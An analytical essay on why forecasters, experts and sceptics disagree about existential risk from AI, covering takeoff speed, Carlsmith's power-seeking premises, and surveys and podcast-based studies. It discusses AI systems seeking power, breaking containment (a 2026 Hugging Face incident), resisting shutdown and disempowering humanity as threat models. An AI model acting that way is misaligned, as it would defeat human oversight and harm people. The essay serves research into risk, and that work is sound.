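Two things change here, the range of outcomes and the deadline. Widening the outcomes but keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' from well over a hundred to about five, but increases the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 27. Extending the deadline as well reduces the gap to 10 points.

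Timing therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between concerned people and sceptics. Many sceptics think AI could eventually do terrible harm but doubt that it will happen this century. Several described their own estimates as worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high. This result is much less relevant to Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both expect events to unfold within decades at most. Nobody can check forecasts for the year 3023, and the research on forecasting accuracy that the institute cites mostly covers questions that resolve within two years.

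### The 2030 questions at the end of 2026

Most of the study's questions don't close until 2030, but some can be compared with events already.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Risk with and without it, concerned | Risk with and without it, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
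| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.78% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The mathematics question required AI to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so the answer appears to be "yes". Formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has to agree that someone found the key pieces of the proof by prompting an AI system.

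Few forecasters expected this so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

The 2023 participants expected the proof to have little effect on their views. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% after such a success and at 23.75% without one, so it would make them slightly less worried. Its information value was 0.29% of the maximum for the concerned and zero for the sceptics. But in November, Christiano cited hundreds of new mathematical results to explain why he was more worried. Hundreds of results in a month are stronger evidence about the pace of progress than one famous proof, so the two reactions can be consistent. People may also be poor at predicting what will alarm them. The concerned participants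 had already underestimated how much policy news would affect them.

The coding question requires an AI that reliably writes long programs without bugs, so progress in programming alone doesn't settle it. Both groups gave this almost the same probability, so the answer would do little to show which group forecast better. The median sceptic's estimate of AI risk would be the same whether the answer was yes or no.

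The efficiency question probably remains open too, and could stay open until 2030 even if progress is very fast. It requires a hundredfold gain within a month, which would take two years if algorithms became ten times as efficient every year. Because it tests only for a sudden jump, it can't distinguish steady rapid progress from stagnation. The question about US growth can't be resolved without figures up to 2030.

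The 2026 security incidents are more relevant to the best shared crux. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face as an OpenAI model breaking containment. The attack alone wouldn't resolve the crux as "yes", because an evaluator would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, including avoiding being switched off. The question about disabling a power-seeking AI is closer to a "yes" because it lists autonomous hacking as a form of power-seeking, but it also requires that the developers tried to disable or destroy the system because of that behavior.

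These incidents illustrate a problem that the study acknowledges. When imagining a "yes" answer, a sceptic may picture an event that meets the question's wording but does little harm, while a concerned person may picture an AI that defies a government. They then seem to disagree about how to interpret the same event, although they are picturing different ones.

The forecasting question also can't be settled until 2030. In February 2026 the institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that manages many of them, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report was very different from the institute's summary.

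Even after more of the forecasts resolve, the results may not show whom to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups were sometimes badly wrong about AI. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025.

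### Later panels on speed and risk

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The surveys allow some comparisons with the 22 people from 2023, though the participants are different.

Experts and superforecasters no longer seem to differ much about when highly capable AI will arrive. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked both groups when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

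Superforecasters also expect AI to do harm. In the next survey, they gave a 70% chance, and the experts 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

The same survey asked directly how the pace of progress affects the risk. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years were:

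| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said this is because rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is also the mechanism in the simple takeoff explanation.

The difference is almost as large as the gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast for a catastrophe of the same size was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. If one group had been certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, pace alone could have accounted for most of that gap, but real groups disagree much less about pace. The scenarios also describe how capable AI will be in 2030, not how long it will take to get from human level to far beyond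 it, so slow progress until 2030 could still be followed by a fast takeoff in the 2040s.

Pace also leaves much of the concern in the 2023 study unexplained. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts put the risk of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10%. The concerned participants put the risk of a much more extreme outcome, extinction or a permanent collapse, at 20% by the same date without assuming rapid progress.

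## Splitting the risk into premises and comparing estimates

Another way to locate a disagreement is to have everyone estimate the probability of the same premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six. Other people have since put their own numbers on the same premises, so readers can see which ones they disagree about.

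### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans to achieve goals and understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. The report considers only what happens by 2070.

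| Premise | What it claims | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
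| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. He gives alignment difficulty only 40% partly because he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems. He gives disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, the equivalent of only about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

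He warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the premises, so any comparison by premise has to use the old ones.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, among them philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Later Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters do the same. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

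| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
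| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
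| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

(A second anonymous reviewer skipped a premise and put the total below 0.001%.)

People can give the same overall estimate of the risk while disagreeing about most of the premises. Wallace and the software engineer both estimated it at 2%. Wallace doubts that APS systems will exist by 2070 but thinks they would very probably do enormous damage if they were hard to align. The engineer is nearly sure they will exist by then but expects people to catch the failures early. If they had been surveyed only on the overall risk, their answers would have shown no disagreement.

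### Giving each premise its share of the gap

Multiplication has a useful property here. If one person's estimate is twice another's at one premise and four times as high at a second, and they agree on the rest, their totals differ by a factor of eight. Logarithms turn that product into a sum. For two people A and B with total risks *R* and premise probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₆:

log(*R*ᴬ / *R*ᴮ) = log(*p*₁ᴬ / *p*₁ᴮ) + … + log(*p*₆ᴬ / *p*₆ᴮ)

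Each premise's share of the gap is its logarithmic term divided by the total. In the small example, the factor of two gets a third of the gap and the factor of four gets two thirds, because 8 is 2³ and 4 is 2². The shares don't depend on the base of the logarithm or the order in which the numbers are swapped.

Soares, the pessimist in the table, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He chose his six numbers off the cuff, to the nearest 5%. They multiply to 69%, compared with 0.21% for the superforecasters' medians.

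| Premise | Soares ÷ Carlsmith | Share of that gap | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Share of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.31 | 10% | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 1.25 | 9% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 2.25 | 31% | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 1.46 | 15% | 2.60 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 2.38 | 33% | 8.00 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 1.05 | 2% | 2.38 | 27% |
| All six | 13.4 | 100% | 24.6 | 100% |

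The premises about disempowerment and alignment difficulty together account for almost two thirds of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. The disempowerment premise alone accounts for about the same share of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'.

The negative shares mean that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about those premises. Their first three estimates multiply to a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find them hard to align, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They are sceptical because they think that people will stop the failures before they get out of hand and that losing power to AI might not be a catastrophe, rather than because they think alignment is easy. Carlsmith regards whether losing power would be a catastrophe as substantially an ethical question, and was less inclined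 to defer to forecasters on it.

The superforecasters' shares come with a large caveat, because their median for the overall risk was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures can differ because the median of many people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Measured from 1%, the gap to Carlsmith's estimate is about fivefold instead of twenty-fivefold, so about half of the gap that the table divides up disappears on a logarithmic scale.

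Shares of this kind also describe ratios, which can give a very different picture from percentage points. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to 10%, he covered a quarter of the distance to Soares's 69% on the logarithmic scale but only about 8% of it in percentage points. Ratios seem the more natural measure of the gap between concerned people and sceptics, whose estimates are all small, but it is less clear which measure suits the gap between moderates and pessimists.

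### Where takeoff speed enters

None of the six premises is about takeoff speed, so its share of both gaps is zero. This is partly deliberate. Carlsmith thinks a fast takeoff, a sudden jump or an intelligence explosion could make an important difference, but he assumes none of them because he thinks serious risk can arise without them.

Speed still affects his estimates, mainly through what he calls correction, which is people noticing an AI seeking power and stopping it. He expects many warning shots (early failures in weaker systems) before any failure costs a trillion dollars, which is one reason he gives high-impact failures only 65%. Rapid progress would leave less time to learn from these early failures. Explaining his 40% for disempowerment, he says large failures needn't grow into a total loss of control, "especially in slower take-off scenarios".

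Takeoff matters even more at this step for Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), he accepts Carlsmith's numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but halves the one for disempowerment. He expects APS systems to emerge in a world full of other capable AI, where rivals would keep a rogue system in check much as countries and companies now restrain one another. He thinks the case for doom depends either on AI systems deceiving people together for years or on "foom", a sudden leap by one system. Carlsmith answers that humans disempowered chimpanzees without any single human taking over the world. Many AI systems could likewise hold one another in check while none is under human control.

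Soares's argument about the scale of the failure depends partly on speed. He thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, and that progress might jump past that level over a weekend. If so, the warning shots Carlsmith counts on mostly won't happen. Soares also expects people to waste any they do get. He calls COVID a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and predicts that the world still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents. He thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could lead to worldwide research bans. Soares concedes that such a disaster might be enough, but says it won't happen because the range of capability between causing it and killing everyone is too narrow.

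So a slower takeoff would remove one of Soares's reasons for giving these premises 95% and leave the other. Carlsmith also asked Soares whether AI that speeds up AI research plays much part in his thinking. According to Rob Bensinger's summary, Soares replied that it might determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years, but that this matters much less for survival than how well prepared people are when it starts. This is clear evidence that a takeoff twelve times as long is a minor crux for at least one leading pessimist.

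Carlsmith also asked how optimistic Soares would be if takeoff were slower, or if it were harder for one AI to overpower the rest of the world. Numerical answers would have shown how much of the gap comes from takeoff. The published summary of Soares's reply includes no numbers, only his view that it was pretty clear a sufficiently intelligent AI could gain enough of an advantage to overpower the rest of the world.

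The missing numbers matter because very different beliefs can produce the same 40%. Suppose Carlsmith had thought disempowerment 30% likely in a slow takeoff and 80% likely in a fast one, with a 20% chance of a fast one. The average is 40%. Someone who agreed with both estimates but was certain of a fast takeoff would say 80%, and takeoff speed would account for about three quarters of the distance to Soares's 95% at that premise. If the two estimates were instead 38% and 48%, the average would still be 40%, but certainty of a fast takeoff would account for only about a seventh of the distance.

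Takeoff speed could also affect estimates of alignment difficulty. Soares thinks alignment is too hard to finish between when the first team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. Carlsmith expects years of useful work on systems advanced enough to show the real problem. The three premises that speed most clearly affects account for 79% of the gap between the two men's estimates, but multiplying the premises' probabilities doesn't show how much of that 79% is due to speed.

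Even a belief with its own premise can affect the estimates for other premises. In this comparison, timelines account for 10% of the gap with Soares, but he also says he would be much more hopeful if human-level AI came after 2070. The date therefore also affects his view of alignment, so 10% is probably too low.

### Soares's objection to multiplying stages

Soares thinks the method pushes estimates down, a problem critics call the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so with *n* premises the overall estimate tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

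Soares's deeper complaint is that the premises are correlated. If the first few come true, they probably share a common cause that should make the later ones much more likely. Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally probable, and that high-impact failures and disempowerment are each 90% likely in a fast takeoff and 10% likely in a slow one. Each premise is then 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if the failures happen, takeoff is probably fast, so the chance of disempowerment should rise to 82% and the product to 41%. Anyone who forgets this adjustment gets too low a total, and seems to disagree with Soares about disempowerment when they have only overlooked the correlation.

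Carlsmith had tried to reduce such biases by rewriting the argument with three premises. That version also gave him about 5%, though he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also wrote positive versions, which give the probability of a good outcome at each step, to address a separate concern that people may put a low probability on any claim to seem sceptical. Soares replies that the positive versions don't answer his objection, because in them humanity survives if any one step goes well. He wants survival treated as requiring several things to go right. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Modest-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival.

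Carlsmith answers that some arguments do have many steps. To estimate the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, for example, you have to multiply the probabilities. He says an argument should be divided where its parts are truly separate, and a cause that drives several premises should become a premise itself. He thinks three premises is close to the minimum for this argument, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail at it. He also doubts that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions for survival. For instance, it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or an only moderately competent field might solve alignment if the problem is easy.

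Some evidence suggests that Soares is right about the direction of the bias. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel writes that his total of 0.4% surprised him, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44%, but he puts the risk at 65%, partly to correct for this problem. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he too was open to the possibility that using so many steps had pulled the estimates down. He told Soares that he was considering a higher number for disempowerment, because failures that large would often go together with a complete loss of control.

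The bias can't explain most of the disagreement, though. Soares went through the same six steps and arrived at 69%, so multiplying the steps' probabilities doesn't always give a low number. Even a fivefold correction, about the size of Garfinkel's, would raise Carlsmith's estimate only to 26%. Carlsmith also points out that a flaw in this method doesn't make a direct guess any better, because a direct guess can hide necessary steps.

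### The choice of premises decides which cruxes appear

This method can assign a share of the disagreement to a belief only if that belief is one of the premises. Thorstad, a philosopher, gives the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 0.1%, and this premise accounts for nearly half of the enormous gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. But he may not think alignment is easy in the usual sense. His review asked for a better argument that AI systems with all sorts of goals would seek power, and his *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical attempts to prove that they would. Carlsmith's list has no separate premise for this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists power-seeking as its own claim, so Thorstad's doubts would probably appear under that claim instead.

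A shorter list of premises shows less about where people disagree. Carlsmith's three-premise version combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe into one premise, which accounts for 55% of the gap between his estimate and Soares's. That version doesn't show whether they disagree about how often AI will fail, whether people can recover, or whether losing power would be a catastrophe. Premises based on Soares's argument about survival would make preparation time, technical difficulty and the competence of researchers the cruxes instead. Carlsmith even suggests a version in which the main crux would be how far to trust Yudkowsky. Its only two steps are that human-level AI will arrive by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens next.

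Takeoff speed is hard to express as a premise. Each premise in a product must be necessary for the catastrophe, and hardly anyone in this debate thinks a slow takeoff would be perfectly safe. A premise such as "takeoff is fast" would leave out every catastrophe that follows a slow takeoff. Aschenbrenner could come close to writing such a premise, because he thinks doom requires either foom or years of coordinated deception, but Carlsmith couldn't. The method therefore attributes none of the disagreement to takeoff speed, and would do so even if speed were the main disagreement between the two sides.

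In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith named fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general as the main things that might make several premises come true together. He said he hoped to work on versions of the argument built around such common causes, in which some risk would remain even if takeoff were slow. Those versions would include an explicit estimate for takeoff speed, but the total risk would no longer be a simple product of the premises' probabilities, so logarithms alone couldn't divide up the gap between two people's estimates.

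## Surveys and transcripts as sources of cruxes

Researchers can identify premises from what people say when they explain their views at length, instead of choosing the premises in advance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours about technology and its future. The first version came out in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

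### From interviews to disagreements

Koçak and colleagues had language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then split the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise can be a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. If an argument needed a premise the guest never stated, the models added it. They did this for about three quarters of the conclusions. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

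On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and a single guest could have some of each. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs. Koçak and colleagues dropped the 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same guest. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs.

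The models searched those pairs for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same point. They labeled a divergence derivative if settling another one would make it disappear, and a root otherwise. They found three roots and four derivative divergences between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy.

| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will capability arrive gradually? | Superintelligence will emerge through a series of slightly smarter systems. | AI will keep improving, start modifying itself and interact with malevolent people. | Root |
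| 2. Can good AI systems stop rogue ones? | Many developers will have AI, so people can turn the good systems against the rogue ones. | An existential failure allows no second chance. | Root |
| 3. Does the history of countermeasures apply? | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. | An existential failure allows no second chance. | Root |
| 4. Do guardrails added step by step work? | Developers can start with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go. | Permanent safety requires software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. | Derives from 1 |
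| 5. Can developers build in obedience? | Some designs can include explicit rules such as "obey humans". | No check gives complete certainty, especially if a system modifies itself. | Derives from 1 |
| 6. Is better AI safer AI? | Better systems are more useful and easier to control. | A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. | Derives from 1 |
| 7. Which analogy fits? | Turbojets, which became safe through decades of refinement | A perpetual motion machine, which is impossible | Derives from 1 |

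The models' summary of the divergence in the first row combines two questions, whether progress will be gradual and whether people can control the result. Yampolskiy's side is about control. He could accept LeCun's forecast of gradual progress and still think that nobody can keep constantly changing software free of bugs for a hundred years. The four derivative divergences also seem to depend mostly on control. Settling whether AI will arrive gradually may therefore remove fewer than the five of seven divergences it appears to.

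The other two roots also overlap, because both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. This premise is close to Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try.

The sorting into roots and derivatives is one of the less certain steps. For existential risk, the first two models' classifications both matched the final one in 72.5% of cases. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the sorting.

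Takeoff speed doesn't appear in the disagreement between another pair, the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Their two root disagreements are whether claims about existential risk are testable and whether the story of an AI escaping human control contradicts itself. The models classified their disagreement about whether an escaped AI could improve itself and kill everyone as a consequence of the second. The comparison uses only one argument from each man, but the absence of takeoff speed is notable because Yudkowsky is the pessimist whose views people most often explain by it.

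### Which kinds of premise divide people

Facts are the most common kind of premise, so many disagreements would be about facts even if people disagreed about premises at random. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the two arguments.

LeCun's argument has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has eight. Of these 23, 12 are facts (52%), seven are causal claims (30%), three are forecasts (13%) and one is a definition (4%). Their three roots are one forecast, one causal claim and one fact, or a third each. Forecasts are therefore about 20 percentage points more common among the roots than among the premises, and facts about 19 points less common. Averaging such comparisons over the 7,477 pairs with at least one divergence gives:

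| Type of premise | Share of roots | Baseline | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

The intervals are wide despite the large number of pairs because all the pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions. Even so, the guests clearly disagree more about what will happen and what causes what, and less about present facts, than their mix of premises would suggest. The method doesn't produce this pattern automatically. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions, forecasts were no more common among the roots than among the premises.

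These percentages are for types of premise, not topics, so none of them is the share of the disagreement that comes from takeoff speed. The simple takeoff explanation needs both a forecast that AI will arrive gradually and a causal claim that gradual arrival lets people fix problems in time. LeCun's argument contains both. His only other forecast is that personal AI assistants will block persuasive messages from hostile AI, much as a spam filter would.

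The views in a pair can also be years apart. An optimist from 2018 may be matched with a pessimist from 2026, even though the optimist might have changed their mind by then. Some of the apparent disagreement about forecasts could therefore come from comparing expectations before and after several years of rapid progress.

### How often guests argue about takeoff

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group arguments that rely on the same causal story, then sorted the groups by hand under five questions. The table adds up the arguments in their supplement, with the number of speakers in brackets. A speaker who used two causal stories counts twice.

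| Question | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Share of all arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 (20) | 35 (33) | 26% |
| Can people engineer motivation, alignment and control? | 29 (27) | 35 (30) | 30% |
| Is the danger human misuse or autonomous AI? | 12 (12) | 16 (16) | 13% |
| Will AI be humanity's protector or its successor? | 20 (18) | 16 (13) | 17% |
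| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 (19) | 13 (13) | 15% |

The first question is a close second to alignment and control, but it covers more than takeoff. Only 27 of its 56 arguments are mainly about sudden progress, self-improvement or AI outpacing safety work, and those 27 make up about one in eight of all the arguments. Another 21 are partly about speed. In ten of these, the claim is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is as much about when AI will arrive as about how fast it will then advance. In the other 11, the claim is that technology in general, including biotechnology and nanotechnology, is advancing faster than human wisdom. The remaining eight, such as the argument that AI gives little help to anyone trying to make a bioweapon, have little to do with speed.

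Some arguments about speed also appear under other questions. Six of the pessimistic arguments about control start from the claim that AI will quickly pass human level.

The totals also depend on how finely the models divide what people say. Koçak and colleagues' system extracted 109 arguments from 30 summaries in November 2025 and, after they revised it, 200 from the same summaries in June 2026. Shares may be more stable than totals, but small differences between shares mean little.

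A more basic problem is that people may not talk most about what influences them most. Guests respond to the host's questions and choose points that listeners can follow. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may differ from what led them to their opinions. Ten optimists saw no near-term path to superintelligence, but the study didn't measure how much more worried they would be if one appeared. Some might change their minds completely, while others might fall back on a different argument.

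The guests aren't a representative sample of AI researchers either. They include entrepreneurs, writers and other public figures. One optimistic argument, which counts as much as any other, is that men who are used to being the cleverest person around talk about existential risk because AI threatens their status.

### Field's survey of AI experts

A survey can ask everyone the same questions, including people who would never appear on a podcast. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses, about two thirds from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers.

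Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
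| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
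| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it won't have its own goals, that people can turn it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop its own drives and to think researchers should be concerned.

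These are clusters of answers rather than two sharply separated camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Two of the linked statements, that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned, are also almost conclusions about the risk, so their correlation with other beliefs about danger is unsurprising.

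None of the nine statements is about takeoff. The first is about how far away AGI is. The "timelines" that Field relates to people's beliefs are the dates by which they would like someone to build AGI. His clusters can't show that beliefs about agency matter more than beliefs about takeoff, because respondents had no chance to disagree about takeoff. Their answers may still partly reflect their beliefs about takeoff, since someone who thinks people can always turn off a misbehaving AI presumably expects them to notice the problem in time.

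Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But this gap could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

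His own experiment gives little support to the idea that reading changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed respondents' views. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project also hardly changed theirs, though they spent far longer on the arguments.

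The survey had a response rate of about 10% and included only around ten safety researchers, so it is a rough guide to how the professions differ. It also has much the same limitation as the podcast study, since both compare broadly reassuring views with broadly worried ones. Christiano and Soares would probably both reject the claims that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off, which would put them in the same cluster even though their estimates of the risk are far apart.

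### Surveys that ask about both takeoff and alignment

To find out whether views on takeoff and alignment are correlated, researchers have to ask the same people about both. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that came close to doing this. Of the AI experts surveyed, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, 50% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty.

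The same survey included a question about the AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI could be a problem. But the published tables list the answers to each question separately, so they don't show whether people who expected an intelligence explosion were more likely to accept Russell's argument.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey that asked more directly about difficulty, reports that 57% of respondents thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Even if the same people had also given the 2017 answers about an explosion, the 29% who found one likely could all have been among the 57%, or none of them could have been. The totals therefore don't show whether people who think an explosion is likely are more or less inclined to think alignment is hard.

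Small polls of specialists haven't filled the gap. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* describes 14 polls of 14 researchers, on subjects ranging from benchmarks to what AGI would mean for animals. CaML calls the work an initial probe and asks for research that tracks the field's main disagreements more accurately.

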